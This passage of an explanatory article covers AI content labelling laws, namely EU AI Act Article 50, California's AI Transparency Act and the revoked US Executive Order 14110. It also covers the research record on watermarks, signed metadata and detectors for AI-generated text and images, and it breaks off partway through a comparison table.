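# Laws requiring labels on AI-generated content: EU AI Act Article 50 and California's SB 942

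## How AI content is marked, and what the 2023 US order asked for

AI labelling laws require companies to disclose that text, images, audio or video came from an AI system. Two such laws, Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act and California's AI Transparency Act (usually called SB 942, its bill number), have applied since August 2026. Companies covered by these laws must put a mark in what their systems produce, which is a signal that software can read as a sign of AI origin, and must give people a way to check for it. Some content must also carry a label, which is a notice that people can see or hear. The US federal government began its own work on the subject in October 2023, when President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

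The rules exist because people can no longer reliably tell synthetic content from real content by looking or listening. *Reducing Risks Posed by Synthetic Content* (2024), a survey of the field by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), cites a 2024 experiment in which people judging audio and visual material did about as well as chance, and a 2023 experiment with the same result for text. It also cites a more hopeful 2023 finding that experienced chatbot users correctly sorted machine-written answers from human ones between 61% and 100% of the time, depending on the language and subject. Generators have improved a great deal since then. *Verifiable Provenance and Watermarking for Generative AI* (Laitinen-Fredriksson Lundström-Imanov and Abdullayeva, 2026) reports that photorealistic still images now fool even trained observers in controlled studies.

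The company that runs a generator knows, when it generates a file, that the content is synthetic. Marking means recording that fact in the file or alongside it, so that nobody has to work it out later from the pixels. The difficulty is keeping the record with the file.

### Four ways to mark one image

Suppose someone asks a commercial image generator for a photograph of a flooded railway station and posts the result on a social network. A stranger takes a screenshot and shares it in a group chat. The chat app compresses it, and a member of the group uploads the compressed copy to a second network with the caption "this morning". Quite possibly, none of them meant to hide anything.

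The simplest tool is a visible label, which can be a logo or the words "AI-generated" in a corner of the picture, or a notice that the network shows next to the post. Anyone can read it without software. A label inside the picture survives screenshots and compression, but cropping removes it, and NIST points out that people sometimes edit out small visible marks by accident. A notice next to the post is more fragile because it is part of the network's page, not the picture. The screenshot of the station loses it unless the stranger included that part of the screen.

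Signed metadata is a cryptographically signed record of origin attached to a file. It might state which generator made an image, when, and what edits followed. To sign it, the company's software computes a hash of the image (a short string that changes if any part of the image changes) and signs the hash and the record together with a private key that only the company holds. Anyone with suitable software can use the matching public key to check that the company signed this record for this image and that neither has been altered since. A certificate from a trusted authority ties the key to the company's name. The main open standard is C2PA, from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, an industry group.

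Signed metadata gives more information about a file than any other mark, but its reliability depends on the signer. The signature proves that the company vouched for the record, which can still be wrong or incomplete. NIST gives the example of a camera that signs a photograph as its own after its built-in AI has altered the image. Ordinary handling also easily destroys signed metadata. A screenshot is a new file without the original record. Social networks often strip metadata on upload, partly for privacy, since it can reveal where and when someone took a picture. The image of the flooded station may well have lost its record on the first upload, before anyone took a screenshot.

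A watermark is an imperceptible pattern in the content itself that a matching detector can find. In the crudest version, the generator's software overwrites the least significant bit of certain pixels. The change is invisible, but compression or cropping destroys it. Better schemes spread the signal across the whole image. Some adjust the balance of the image's spatial frequencies. Others add a pattern to the random noise that a diffusion model, the usual kind of image generator, turns into a picture. In a third group, which includes Google's SynthID, engineers train one machine-learning system to add the pattern and usually another to detect it. The patterns in these better schemes normally survive compression and light editing with only a small loss of confidence in detection, and they usually survive screenshots too. The watermark is more likely to reach the second network than anything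 else the company attached to the station picture.

A watermark is also the mark that the fewest people can read, because reading it requires its detector, and companies often keep the detector or its key private. Detection is statistical, so it produces some false alarms and some misses. Many watermarks indicate only that they are present, because space is limited and repeating the signal to make it sturdier leaves less for other information. Text has even less space, since the watermark has to work through the choice of words.

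Fingerprinting and logging do not change the picture. The company keeps a copy of each output (logging) or a hash of it (fingerprinting) and compares a questioned image with the collection. An ordinary cryptographic hash cannot match the compressed copy of the station, because the slightest change to a file produces a completely different value. A perceptual hash gives similar values to pictures that look alike, so it tolerates compression and changes of brightness or colour but produces some false matches. Only someone with access to the company's database, or to a service that queries it, can check an image. NIST left the logging of outputs to future work because researchers had not yet studied in any depth whether it is effective, scales up or protects privacy.

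The main argument for using several of these tools at once is that they fail in different circumstances. If a network strips the signed record from a file, a watermark can still hold an identifier that leads back to the record in an online repository. The EU's voluntary Code of Practice also combines tools. According to IPTC, the news industry's technical standards body, companies that sign the Code commit to signed metadata and a watermark, with fingerprinting or logging as an option.

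### Finding a mark and guessing from style

For the purposes of these laws, a detection tool checks content for a given company's marks. Many products sold as "AI detectors" are instead classifiers, which use no record of origin. They estimate whether a machine made the content by looking for traces such as shadows that do not match the light, statistical regularities in the pixels, or unusually predictable wording.

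If a detection tool finds a mark, that is good evidence that the company's system produced the content, leaving aside forgery and the detector's error rate. A missing mark shows very little, because the station picture might have come from another company's generator or a camera, or might have lost its mark on the way. A proper check means trying one company after another, and IPTC notes that fact-checkers currently have to upload an image by hand to each provider's system. If marking became nearly universal, a missing mark would be more informative, at least where one would expect to find a mark.

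Classifiers can check any file, whatever its source, but they have performed poorly in the case that matters, when the checker does not know which generator to suspect. NIST cites a 2023 paper in which image classifiers were right 61% to 70% of the time on images from unfamiliar generators, and a 2022 paper in which the range was 50% to 62%. Random guessing on an even mix would score 50%. Text classifiers did little better than chance on short passages, but when given one synthetic and one human text of about 750 words, they scored the synthetic one higher about 90% of the time. They also flagged English by non-native speakers as machine-written more often than English by native speakers, which is a problem for a tool that teachers or employers might use. All these figures come from older generators and classifiers, and both have changed since.

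### What Executive Order 14110 contained

Biden signed the order on 30 October 2023. It was published in the Federal Register as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023) and fills 36 pages, about one of which covers synthetic content. The order defines synthetic content broadly, as images, video, audio and text that algorithms have generated or significantly modified. Section 4.5 sets a sequence of tasks, each with a deadline that runs from the one before.

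1. Within 240 days of the order, which meant by late June 2024, the Secretary of Commerce had to send the White House a report on existing and possible methods for authenticating content, labelling synthetic content (watermarking is the order's example) and detecting it. The report also had to cover ways to stop generators from producing child sexual abuse material or intimate images of real people without their consent, and ways to test the software involved.
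2. Within 180 days of that report, Commerce had to develop guidance on tools and practices for authentication and detection, and then update it periodically.
3. Within a further 180 days, the Office of Management and Budget, the White House budget office, had to tell federal agencies how to label and authenticate the content that they themselves produce or publish. The purpose was public confidence in official government material.

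Had every office used its full time, the third step would have fallen due in June 2025.

Section 4.5 gives instructions only to federal offices, so it did not require any company to mark or label anything. This was a choice, since Biden did place duties on companies elsewhere in the same order. Section 4.2 directed the Commerce Department to use the Defense Production Act to require developers of the most powerful models to report on their training and safety tests. The last paragraph of Section 4.5 comes closest to putting commercial pressure on companies. It tells the council that writes federal purchasing rules to consider amending them in light of the guidance. New rules could have reached companies that sell to the government, but the council did not have to adopt any.

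### What NIST concluded

NIST, part of the Commerce Department, was responsible for much of the technical work. It published a draft in April 2024, which NIST's *Develop a report on authenticating, labeling, or detecting synthetic content* links to the report that Section 4.5 required. The final version, AI 100-4, is the survey cited above. It followed on 20 November 2024, according to NIST's *Executive Order on Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

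NIST found some promise in each technique but "no silver bullet", and warned that researchers had not fully examined how well many of them work. Researchers had repeatedly removed most current kinds of watermark, for instance by adding noise to an image and then cleaning it up with another AI model. In text, repeated machine paraphrasing of passages of about 225 words could cut the detection rate to 20%, although longer texts held up much better. Attackers can also forge watermarks to make genuine material look synthetic. In most schemes, separate software running alongside the model adds the watermark, so anyone who downloads an open-weight model (one whose parameters are public) and runs it themselves can usually switch that software off.

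One of the trade-offs NIST describes matters for laws that call for public detection tools. If a company keeps its detector private, everyone depends on that company for answers. Releasing the detector makes checking easy for the public, but it also lets an attacker keep altering an image and testing it until the detector finds nothing. Limiting the number of queries helps, but a company cannot enforce limits on software people run on their own machines.

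NIST was also unsure how labels affect readers. In one study it cites, information about a file's origin lowered trust in manipulated media, as intended. But when that information appeared as incomplete or invalid, people trusted honest media less than if they had seen no information at all. Correctly marked media can still mislead people, for example if a photograph of last year's flood has a valid camera signature but a caption saying it was taken this morning.

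### What the revocation ended

Trump revoked Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, the first day of his new term, along with dozens of Biden's other orders and memoranda (Federal Register, 2025). This cancelled the outstanding instructions, so the budget office no longer had to write guidance on labelling the government's own content, Commerce no longer had to keep its guidance up to date, and the purchasing council no longer had to consider new rules.

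The work agencies had already done under 14110 did not lapse automatically. A second order three days later, the Trump administration's *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), directed White House advisers to review all of it and agencies to suspend, revise or rescind whatever conflicted with the new policy of "global AI dominance". The order required two budget office memoranda to be revised within 60 days, but it did not name AI 100-4.

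AI 100-4 therefore remained in place after the order behind it ended. Laitinen-Fredriksson Lundström-Imanov and Abdullayeva, writing in July 2026, treat it and later agency guidance as the operative federal reference. They also say it contains "explicit requirements" that metadata survive re-encoding by social platforms. This overstates its force, because the NIST document is a survey of techniques that companies can ignore without breaking any rule. The administration's later AI Action Plan addresses synthetic media, but as a problem for the legal system, according to the law firm Paul Hastings' summary, *White House Releases AI Action Plan*.

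## What EU and California law require

Unlike the federal guidance, the EU and California rules are binding, and both began to apply on 2 August 2026. Both put the main burden on the company that provides the generator. They differ on text, visible labels and what must happen after a file leaves that company. California rewrote much of SB 942 in September 2026, so older descriptions of it are wrong on several important points.

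### The duties in Article 50

Article 50 imposes duties on providers and deployers. A provider is a company that places an AI system on the market under its own name. A deployer is a person or body that uses an AI system under its authority, except for personal, non-professional activity. For instance, OpenAI is the provider of ChatGPT, and a newspaper that makes its illustrations with ChatGPT is a deployer.

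Article 50(1) requires providers to design chatbots so that people know they are talking to a machine, unless that is obvious. Article 50(2) requires providers of systems that generate audio, images, video or text to ensure that the output is "marked in a machine-readable format and detectable as artificially generated or manipulated". Their methods must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable "as far as this is technically feasible", with allowance for the type of content, the cost and the state of the art. The Act sets no figure for any of these criteria. The feasibility clause protects providers that cannot do better with existing methods, but it also raises the standard as methods improve.

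Providers do not have to mark the output of a system that only assists with standard editing or does not substantially alter the user's input. This exception would normally cover brightening a photograph of a railway station, but not adding a flood to it.

Article 50(4) requires deployers to disclose that a deepfake is artificial. The Act defines a deepfake as AI-made or AI-altered image, audio or video that resembles existing people, objects, places, entities or events and would falsely appear authentic. In an evidently artistic, satirical or fictional work, a disclosure that does not spoil the work is enough. Deployers must also disclose AI-generated text that they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest. This duty does not apply if the text has gone through human review or editorial control and a person or company holds editorial responsibility for it, as with an AI-written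 newspaper article that an editor has checked. People must receive any required disclosure by the time they first encounter the content.

Regulation 2026/1744, which amended the AI Act, gave providers until 2 December 2026 to comply with the marking duty for systems already on the market before 2 August 2026. National market surveillance authorities enforce Article 50. The European Commission's AI Office also has powers over a system when the same company built both the system and its underlying general-purpose model. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for small and medium-sized companies.

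### The Guidelines and the Code

The European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026) interpret all of Article 50. The Commission has adopted the guidelines, which it published on 20 July, but they do not bind the courts.

Six independent experts led the drafting of the Code of Practice, with more than 187 participants from industry, universities, civil society and governments. According to the European Commission's question-and-answer page, *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, the Code is voluntary and adds nothing to the Act's obligations. Signing gives companies a more predictable way to show that they comply, because enforcement will focus on whether they follow the Code. However, signing is not conclusive proof of compliance, and companies that do not sign must still meet Article 50 another way.

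Signatories must use two layers of marking, signed metadata and a watermark, for images, audio, video and text inside a file such as a PDF. No single technique yet meets all four criteria for this kind of content, as Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues explain in *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*. Plain text, such as a chatbot's answer, cannot carry metadata, so a watermark alone is enough. Text shorter than 200 tokens (about 150 words) needs no watermark, because current methods cannot mark it with even basic reliability. A company may replace the two layers with another technique if it can prove to the authorities that the replacement works at least as well.

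Signatories must also offer a free detection tool, which must be open to the general public if the public may see the content. A company with fewer than a million monthly users may charge heavy users if the tool is expensive to run, but it may not charge journalists, fact-checkers, researchers or authorities. Companies may restrict the detector for plain-text watermarks to verified experts, since its results are less reliable and could mislead people. This restriction is supposed to end when better methods become available.

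The Code requires signatories to make their watermark detectors interoperable by 2 February 2027. This addresses IPTC's complaint that fact-checkers must try one provider's tool after another. Signatories can adopt a standard way to query each other's detectors or build a shared detector. They can also add a signpost, a small, publicly readable mark that software can read to find out which company's detector to use.

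Under the Code, the main element of a deployer's label is the capital letters "AI", placed on the content where people notice them without clicking anything. An audio deepfake opens with a short spoken disclaimer. Deployers may use the EU's free icon, which comes in three variants, or an equivalent.

### California's Act after the September rewrite

The original *AI Transparency Act* (2024) applied to anyone who produced a generative AI system with more than a million monthly users that was publicly accessible in California. These "covered providers" had to do three things for images, video and audio:

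- include a latent disclosure, the Act's term for a hidden machine-readable mark;
- offer users the option of a manifest disclosure, meaning a visible or audible label;
- supply a free detection tool.

AB 853, signed in October 2025, delayed the start of SB 942 from January to August 2026 and added duties for platforms, model-hosting sites and makers of cameras and phones.

This version was in force for just over eight weeks, until 30 September 2026, when Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 1000, which took effect at once. The enacted text, which CalMatters (2026) reproduces, has no user threshold, so the Act now covers a start-up with a few hundred users as well as Google. The text also drops the optional manifest disclosure. The bill's findings suggest that the legislature did this because it thought conflicts between visible and hidden information damage trust.

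The latent disclosure is still required "to the extent it is technically feasible". It must give, directly or through a link, the provider's name, the system's name and version, the time and date, a unique identifier, and whether the system created or altered the content. It must be "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove or tamper with" and must follow or work with recognised industry standards. Minor changes such as cropping or colour correction do not require a latent disclosure. The free tool, now called a disclosure verification tool, must accept uploads and web links and let software query it without visiting the provider's website. Providers may send users to a third party's tool instead.

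The exemptions changed too. The old Act exempted films, television and video games that contain nothing made by users. *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, notes that of these, only the video games remain exempt. Systems designed mainly as assistive technology for disabled people are exempt until 2029.

SB 942 sets a penalty of $5,000 per violation, and each day a provider is in breach counts as a separate violation. At one violation a day, a year of non-compliance would cost about $1.8 million, a much greater threat to a start-up than to a large laboratory. Only the Attorney General, city attorneys and county counsel can sue for the penalty.

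From 1 January 2027 the Act will also apply to large online platforms, meaning social networks, file-sharing services, search engines and mass-messaging services with more than two million monthly users. AB 2713, which Newsom signed on the same day as SB 1000, sets out their duties (reproduced in CalMatters, 2026). They must check content for provenance data (information about its origin and editing history), show users whether that data identifies the content as AI-made or camera-made, and let them inspect it. They must not knowingly remove this data if keeping it is technically feasible.

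*California’s nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (2026), from the Governor of California, lists a ban on deleting digital watermarks among that day's new laws. If this refers to AB 2713, the description is too broad, because platforms have no duty toward data that does not comply or interoperate with widely adopted specifications from an established standards body. When the EU's drafters finished their Code in June, they found that such standards existed for signed metadata but not yet for watermarks. For now, then, the platform duty mostly protects signed metadata, which is lost when someone takes a screenshot.

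Also from January 2027, sites that host models for download may not knowingly offer a generative AI system that fails to place the required disclosures. Cameras, phones and recorders first produced for sale in California from 2028 must embed a latent disclosure by default, as far as is technically feasible, so that genuine recordings also carry a record of their origin.

No private or federal lawsuit against this Act appears to have been filed so far. The closest case concerns a different California law, which requires companies to disclose what is in their training data. A district court denied a request by Elon Musk's company xAI to block that law, and the state has asked the Ninth Circuit appeals court to uphold the denial, according to Law360's *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers*. The appeal could affect the AI Transparency Act because both laws compel AI companies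 to disclose facts.

### The two laws side by side

In Senator Josh Becker's press release *California's Landmark AI Transparency Law Took Effect August 1* (2026), the chairs of the EU group that wrote the marking rules describe those rules as "aligned" with California's. (The date in the title is a day earlier than the statute's.) This is broadly right for images, audio and video, and a company could probably build one marking system for both, but the rules do not align much beyond that.

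| | EU: Article 50 and the Code | California: AI Transparency Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who must mark | Providers of generative AI systems, whatever their size | Anyone who produces a generative AI system publicly accessible in the state |
| Content | Images, video, audio and text | Images, video and audio |
| Mark | Under the Code, signed metadata plus a watermark; a watermark alone for plain text | Latent disclosure with provider, system, version, time and unique identifier |
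| Visible label | Deployers must label deepfakes and unreviewed public-interest text | None required |
| Checking tool | Free under the Code; text detection may be for experts only | Free and public |
| Platforms | No duty under Article 50 | From 2027, must show and preserve standard provenance data |
| Penalty | Up to €15 million or 3% of turnover | $5,000 per violation, with each day counted separately |

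**A deepfake image.** If the flooded railway station is real but the flood never happened, the picture is a deepfake. In the EU, a generator company that follows the Code puts signed metadata and a watermark in the file. A railway company that generates the picture for a campaign is a deployer and must label it, but a private person who generates it and posts it for fun is not a deployer and need not. The social network and the stranger who takes the screenshot have no duty under Article 50, although the Code encourages signatories that run platforms to preserve metadata. A news site that republishes the screenshot has not used an AI system to make it, so on the plain wording it is not a deployer of that system. By then the metadata is gone, and a reader who wants to check the picture depends on the watermark. Under the Code, marking must withstand ordinary treatment, including screenshots,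 compression and cropping.

In California the generator company must include a latent disclosure, but neither the private person nor the railway company has to label anything. From January 2027 the first network, if it is large enough, must keep the signed record and show users that the picture is AI-made. The second network receives only a compressed screenshot, and it does not have to look for the generator company's watermark if that watermark follows no recognised standard. AB 2713 also covers provenance data "otherwise associated with" content. That might include a signed record in an online repository that can be found through a watermark, but the statute does not specify how hard a platform must search. The reader can still upload the picture to the generator company's verification tool if they can guess which company it is.

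A 300-word news text generated by a chatbot is about 400 tokens long, so the Code requires the chatbot's provider to watermark it. A 120-word text would not need a watermark. A website that automatically publishes the 300-word text without review must label it, but a publisher can omit the label if an editor reviews the text and the publisher takes editorial responsibility. A reader who suspects that the unlabeled text is AI-generated may have no way to check, because the provider can restrict its text detector to verified experts.

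California's Act requires nothing from the provider or publisher of text written by a chatbot, such as a false report of a flood. Platforms have duties only when content has provenance data they can detect, and text pasted into a post contains none. The report would therefore reach readers in California with no mark or label, though a picture of the same flood from the same chatbot would have to carry one.

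### Objections and the drafters' replies

The criteria "effective, interoperable, robust and reliable" are vague. Signatories to the Code must measure how often their detectors go wrong, including after paraphrasing, print-and-scan and deliberate attacks, but neither the law nor the Code sets a maximum error rate. Effectiveness depends on whether people understand the results and has no numerical measure. Bontcheva and colleagues reply that recognised benchmarks do not exist yet. Until they do, companies may test against internal benchmarks and document the results for the authorities to review. The AI Office will review the Code at least every two years.

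Under this arrangement, each company largely chooses the test it has to pass, so two companies with very different miss rates could both believe they comply. A fixed number, though, would have aged quickly. California's wording looks stricter but has the same weakness. Given the removals NIST reported, few marks are literally "extraordinarily difficult to remove". Much will depend on how courts read "technically feasible".

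**Privacy.** A mark could expose the person who made an image, and a detection tool could collect the files people upload to it. Under the Code, companies must delete uploaded content immediately after the check, and any logging of outputs is optional and under the user's control. California forbids providers from collecting or keeping personal information from the tool beyond what compliance strictly requires. The tool may reveal personal information found in a file only if the person concerned has agreed, after a warning that copies already in circulation cannot be recalled.

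The first risk is harder to remove. The Code requires metadata to record only that the content is AI-generated or altered, with a signature and usually a time. California also requires a unique identifier in every file. The identifier need not name anyone, but a company that kept records of its users' outputs could presumably trace it to an account. This would matter to someone who makes satire under a repressive government, for example.

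NIST objected that users can switch off the marking in open-weight models. The AI Act's general exemption for free and open-source systems does not extend to Article 50, so a company that builds an image app on an open-weight model must still mark its output. But Article 50(2) applies to AI systems, and model weights published on their own are not a system. The Code invites model developers to sign and encourages them to build watermarking into the model, where it is harder to remove. Ordinary signatories' terms of use must forbid removing metadata. For open-source releases, the drafters asked only for a note in the documentation alerting users to good practice, because a ban would conflict with the licence.

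California goes further than the EU, with its rule for hosting sites and a procedure for licensees. If a provider knows that an identifiable licensee has modified a system so that it no longer complies, the provider has 72 hours to end the licence or send a notice. A licensee that receives a notice has 96 hours to fix the system or stop using it. If it does neither, the provider must report it to the Attorney General. The original Act instead required the provider to revoke the licence.

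These rules depend heavily on what providers and hosting sites know. SB 1000 does not require providers to monitor licensees, and most people who download a model are anonymous. A hosting site is liable only if it "knowingly" offers a system that does not mark its output. It is unclear whether a model complies when its watermark comes from separate code that a user can delete in a minute. Someone who downloads such a model, deletes the code and posts the resulting deepfake as a private individual probably breaks neither law.

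## Theory and laboratory tests of watermarks

Both laws require marking only as far as it is technically feasible, so how much they require depends on how well watermarks can work. Text is harder to watermark than other media, and only the EU law requires companies to mark it.

### How a text watermark works

The best-documented design is Google's SynthID-Text, which Dathathri, See and colleagues (2024) describe in *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs*. A language model writes one token at a time. At each step it calculates a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the software then draws one at random according to those probabilities. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026), which explains a version of the same method, gives the example of a sentence that begins "The weather today was cold and". The next word could well be "overcast"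 or "grey", and it rarely matters which. The watermark settles such choices with a secret key:

1. The software combines the last four tokens with the key to get a number. Anyone who has the key can work out the same number later from the text alone.
2. From this number it calculates a series of scores for each candidate token, all of them 0 or 1. To anyone without the key, the scores look like coin tosses.
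3. It draws a set of candidates, say eight, using the model's own probabilities. A likely token can turn up several times.
4. The candidates meet in pairs, as in a knockout tournament. The higher first score wins in the first round, the higher second score in the second round, and so on, with random choice settling ties. The last token left goes into the text.

A tournament with eight candidates takes three rounds. Dathathri and colleagues generally used 30 rounds, which would require starting with more than a billion candidates, so the software calculates the outcome directly instead of running the tournament.

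The detector needs the key but not the language model. It recalculates the scores of every token in a text and takes their average. Unmarked text should average about 0.5, because its author chose the words without regard to the scores. Marked text should average higher, because watermarking favors tokens with high scores.

In a single round, the signal comes from cases where the two draws differ. Suppose "overcast" and "grey" are equally likely. Half the time, both draws give the same word, which scores 1 with probability 1/2. The other half of the time, the draws differ and the winner scores 1 unless both words score 0, so the probability is 3/4. Overall, the chosen word scores 1 with probability 5/8, or 0.625. For "2 + 2 =", another of Anthropic's examples, both draws will almost certainly be "4", so the probability stays at about 1/2. *Watermarking* (Delbianco, Tohmé and Acciarri, 2026)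 uses the general formula for one round, 1/2 + (1 − C)/4, where C is the chance that two draws give the same token.

Watermarks are harder to detect in short texts because chance has more influence on a short average. Over 25 unmarked tokens, a one-round average typically strays from 0.5 by about 0.1, nearly as much as the 0.125 that the watermark adds in the "overcast" example. Over 400 tokens, it strays by only 0.025. Real text also contains many forced words, so its signal is weaker than in this example and takes more text to detect. Computer code has both problems, since many programs are short and often only one token is correct.

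If every match has two competitors, the watermark does not change the model's probabilities when they are averaged over all possible keys, so on average "grey" comes up exactly as often as it would have without the watermark. But separate answers to the same prompt become somewhat more alike. Matches with more competitors give a stronger signal but lower the quality of the text. Google uses the two-competitor version in Gemini. When it compared about 20 million live responses with and without the watermark, the rates of thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback were practically the same.

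### An independent test of the published method

Google ran that comparison itself and published only totals. Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday ran an independent test in *Watermarks Without Verification* (2026), after some Claude users objected that Anthropic's new watermark would damage code. They ran Google's public SynthID-Text code on two open-weight models, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, because outsiders cannot switch off the watermark in Claude or Gemini.

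The researchers gave each model 500 open-ended prompts and generated three answers to each. Two started from the same random seed (the number that fixes the sequence of random draws), one with the watermark and one without. The third had no watermark and a different seed. Comparing the two unwatermarked answers showed how much ordinary answers to the same prompt differ. The researchers did the same with 364 programming problems, with ten attempts at each, and decided before the runs how small a difference would count as no difference.

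Watermarked prose passed every quality test. Watermarking changed perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is according to another language model, by 0.3% on both models, while changing only the seed changed it by 1.5% on Llama. An AI judge that was not told which answer was watermarked rated most pairs as ties and showed no clear preference overall. Human raters might have noticed differences that the AI judge missed, though Dathathri and colleagues found no significant preference among human raters in their own smaller controlled test.

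Of the programs Gemma wrote, 61.8% passed their tests with the watermark and 61.4% without it. Llama's pass rate was 60.7% with the watermark and 63.8% without it, a loss of about 3 points. This loss is unlikely to be due to chance, and its margin of error extends just past 5 points, the limit the researchers had set in advance.

Detection was much weaker. With the threshold set so that 1% of unmarked texts would trigger a false alarm, the detector caught 39% of marked prose at 200 tokens, the length at which the Code starts to require a watermark. At 400 tokens, or about 300 words, it caught 59% on Gemma and 56% on Llama. Given one marked and one unmarked computer program, it would score the marked one higher only 55% to 57% of the time, little better than chance. Between 25% and 31% of the programs were identical with and without the watermark.

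### What a flag is worth

Suppose an editor checks 1,000 texts of 200 tokens each, and 100 of them carry the watermark. At these rates the detector correctly flags 39 and misses 61. It also flags 9 of the 900 unmarked texts, so about four in five flags are correct. The absence of a flag is very weak evidence that a text is unmarked, because 6% of the unflagged texts are marked, compared with 10% of all the texts.

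If only 10 of the 1,000 texts are marked, the detector finds about 4 of them and wrongly flags about 10 others, so most of its flags are false. With 400-token texts, it still finds only about 6. A stricter threshold would reduce the false flags but miss more marked texts. A school that acted on every flag would do the most harm if few of its students used the chatbot.

These figures come from tests of the published method on two small models, not on Claude, Gemini or any other product. A company could do better with a stronger setting or a trained detector, since Nemecek and colleagues used a plain average. It could also do worse, because larger and more advanced models tend to assign a higher probability to a single next word, which leaves less room for the watermark to affect word choice.

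Editing weakens the signal further. Delbianco and colleagues simulated a one-round watermark whose detector could return "supported", "not supported" or "inconclusive". After random changes to one token in ten, it recognised only 24% of marked 200-token texts and returned "inconclusive" for about two-thirds. At 3,200 tokens it recognised 90%. The texts were artificial and the simulation did not cover paraphrase or translation, so the exact percentages matter less than the pattern. With somewhat heavier editing, a detector calibrated only on unedited output wrongly returned "not supported" for at least 80% of marked texts.

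### Can any watermark resist a determined remover?

Probably not, if the remover has capable tools. Zhang, Edelman and colleagues (2023), in *Watermarks in the Sand*, distinguish strong watermarks from weak ones. Nobody with realistic computing power can remove a strong watermark without clearly damaging the content. A weak watermark only has to survive a specified set of changes. Zhang and colleagues proved that strong watermarks are impossible under two assumptions:

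- The attacker can judge whether a new output answers the prompt as well as the original did.
- The attacker can vary an output in ways that often keep its quality and that, over many variations, reach the whole range of good answers.

The result covers every watermarking scheme, including those with a secret key, and the attacker can use much weaker models than the one under attack. Intuitively, a detector with few false alarms must leave most good answers unflagged, so there are always plenty of unmarked answers to find. The new answer does not have to mean the same as the old one. For example, a student who wants to cheat only needs an essay that would get the same grade.

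Researchers disagree about whether real attackers meet these assumptions. *Sandcastles in the Storm* (Harel-Canada, Erol and colleagues, 2025) tested the assumptions on three text watermarks. The best automated judge of quality scored only about 77% on a standard measure of accuracy against human opinion. The altered texts could still be traced to their originals after hundreds of changes, so they had not reached the whole range of good answers. The attacks removed the watermark 26% of the time, but only 10% of the time when counting just the cases where people confirmed that the quality was intact.

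That is good evidence that this kind of attack was inefficient with the models they used, most of them from 2024, but weaker evidence about attackers today. Zhang and colleagues predicted that better models would make both assumptions easier to satisfy, and models have improved a great deal since. Other kinds of attack also work better, as the paraphrasing results that NIST reported show.

*The Coding Limits of Robust Watermarking for Generative Models* (Francati and Venturi, 2025) proves that no cryptographic watermark written in binary code can stay robust if an attacker can change more than half of its encoded bits. It also shows that robust schemes exist below that limit. The limit applies to the hidden code, not to visible pixels or words, so an attacker might exceed it and leave the content looking much the same to a reader.

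Edelman, Zhang and Barak, who helped prove the theorem, called in *Watermarking in the Sand* (2023) for regulation based on realistic assessments of what watermarks can achieve. Delbianco and colleagues argue that Article 50 can meet that standard, because it requires robustness only as far as is technically feasible. A regulator can then ask which ordinary changes a watermark survives, at what error rates, and whether the company tested it honestly. They propose that each provider publish a certificate before release, stating the languages, text lengths and kinds of editing it tested, including the cases where detection failed. The provider would also sign each detection result and recalibrate its detector whenever the system changed.

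This answer is persuasive for the EU rule, since a mark that survives ordinary copying is useful even if a determined forger can remove it. It fits California's wording less well, since "extraordinarily difficult to remove" sounds like a demand for a strong watermark. Delbianco and colleagues also point out that the EU system gives companies a reason not to improve their text detectors. The Code lets a company restrict access to its detector while detection is unreliable, so a company that improves it loses some control over who may use it.

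### Image watermarks do better

The theorem concerns people who are trying to remove a mark. The stranger who took a screenshot of the flooded railway station was not trying to remove one, and image watermarks perform far better than text watermarks in such cases. *SynthID-Image* (Gowal, Bunel and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes robustness, which is resistance to everyday changes, from security, which is resistance to malicious use. Google had by then marked more than ten billion images and video frames. Its researchers wrote that perfect security is impossible, so they aimed to make the most important attacks difficult and expensive.

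The station picture went through several changes in a row, and newer tests also combine changes. *CLaW* (2026) presents an image watermark and tests it on combinations such as cropping, resizing and compression, as well as on restoration by AI tools. Its average F1 score was 0.91, where 1 would mean no misses and no false alarms. Two rival methods beat it after brightness changes and overlays, and after restoration, but did poorly after cropping and resizing. In *WARP*, Abud, Yakushev and colleagues (2026) compared 32 watermarks under 34 kinds of processing and attack, and the results were similarly uneven. Some watermarks that survived standard distortions were highly vulnerable to being overwritten by another watermark. The Code lets companies choose their own tests for now, so a company could choose ones that suit its method.

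Results against deliberate removal have improved too. *SERUM* (2026) describes a watermark whose detector, at a 1% false-alarm rate, found more than 99% of marks after moderate removal attempts, 88% to 91% after stronger ones, and 58% after the harshest. Designers usually test their own watermarks, and attackers who study a particular watermark may remove it more often than the standard attacks do.

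When few pictures carry a mark, even a near-perfect detector can produce as many false flags as true ones (the base-rate problem). If 10 of 1,000 pictures are marked, a detector that finds 99% of marks and has a 1% false-alarm rate will produce about 10 true flags and 10 false ones. Gowal and colleagues tested at a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, which would reduce the false flags in this example to about one.

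### Text methods against the legal criteria

*Watermarking Large Language Models in Europe* (Souverain, 2025) compares the main families of text watermark with the AI Act's four criteria and concludes that none satisfies them all. Replacing words or characters after the model has written them is simple and mostly harmless to quality, but the mark is easy to remove. Methods that influence the choice of each token, such as SynthID-Text, leave a mark that is harder to remove. If the scores that guide this choice depend on more of the preceding tokens, the mark becomes harder to forge but easier to damage by editing. Souverain found building the watermark into the model's parameters most promising, partly because the mark is hard to remove from the text, but it can fade when someone trains the model further.

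Part of this conclusion is less damning than it sounds. Souverain could not score interoperability at all, because hardly anyone had tested it, so no method could have passed all four criteria. The comparison also depends on what the criteria mean, and researchers do not agree on that:

| Criterion | Souverain's reading | Evidence Delbianco and colleagues would accept | What that evidence cannot establish |
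|---|---|---|---|
| Effective | Text quality stays high and the method is easy to use | Share of output covered, and detection rates | That all AI text carries a mark |
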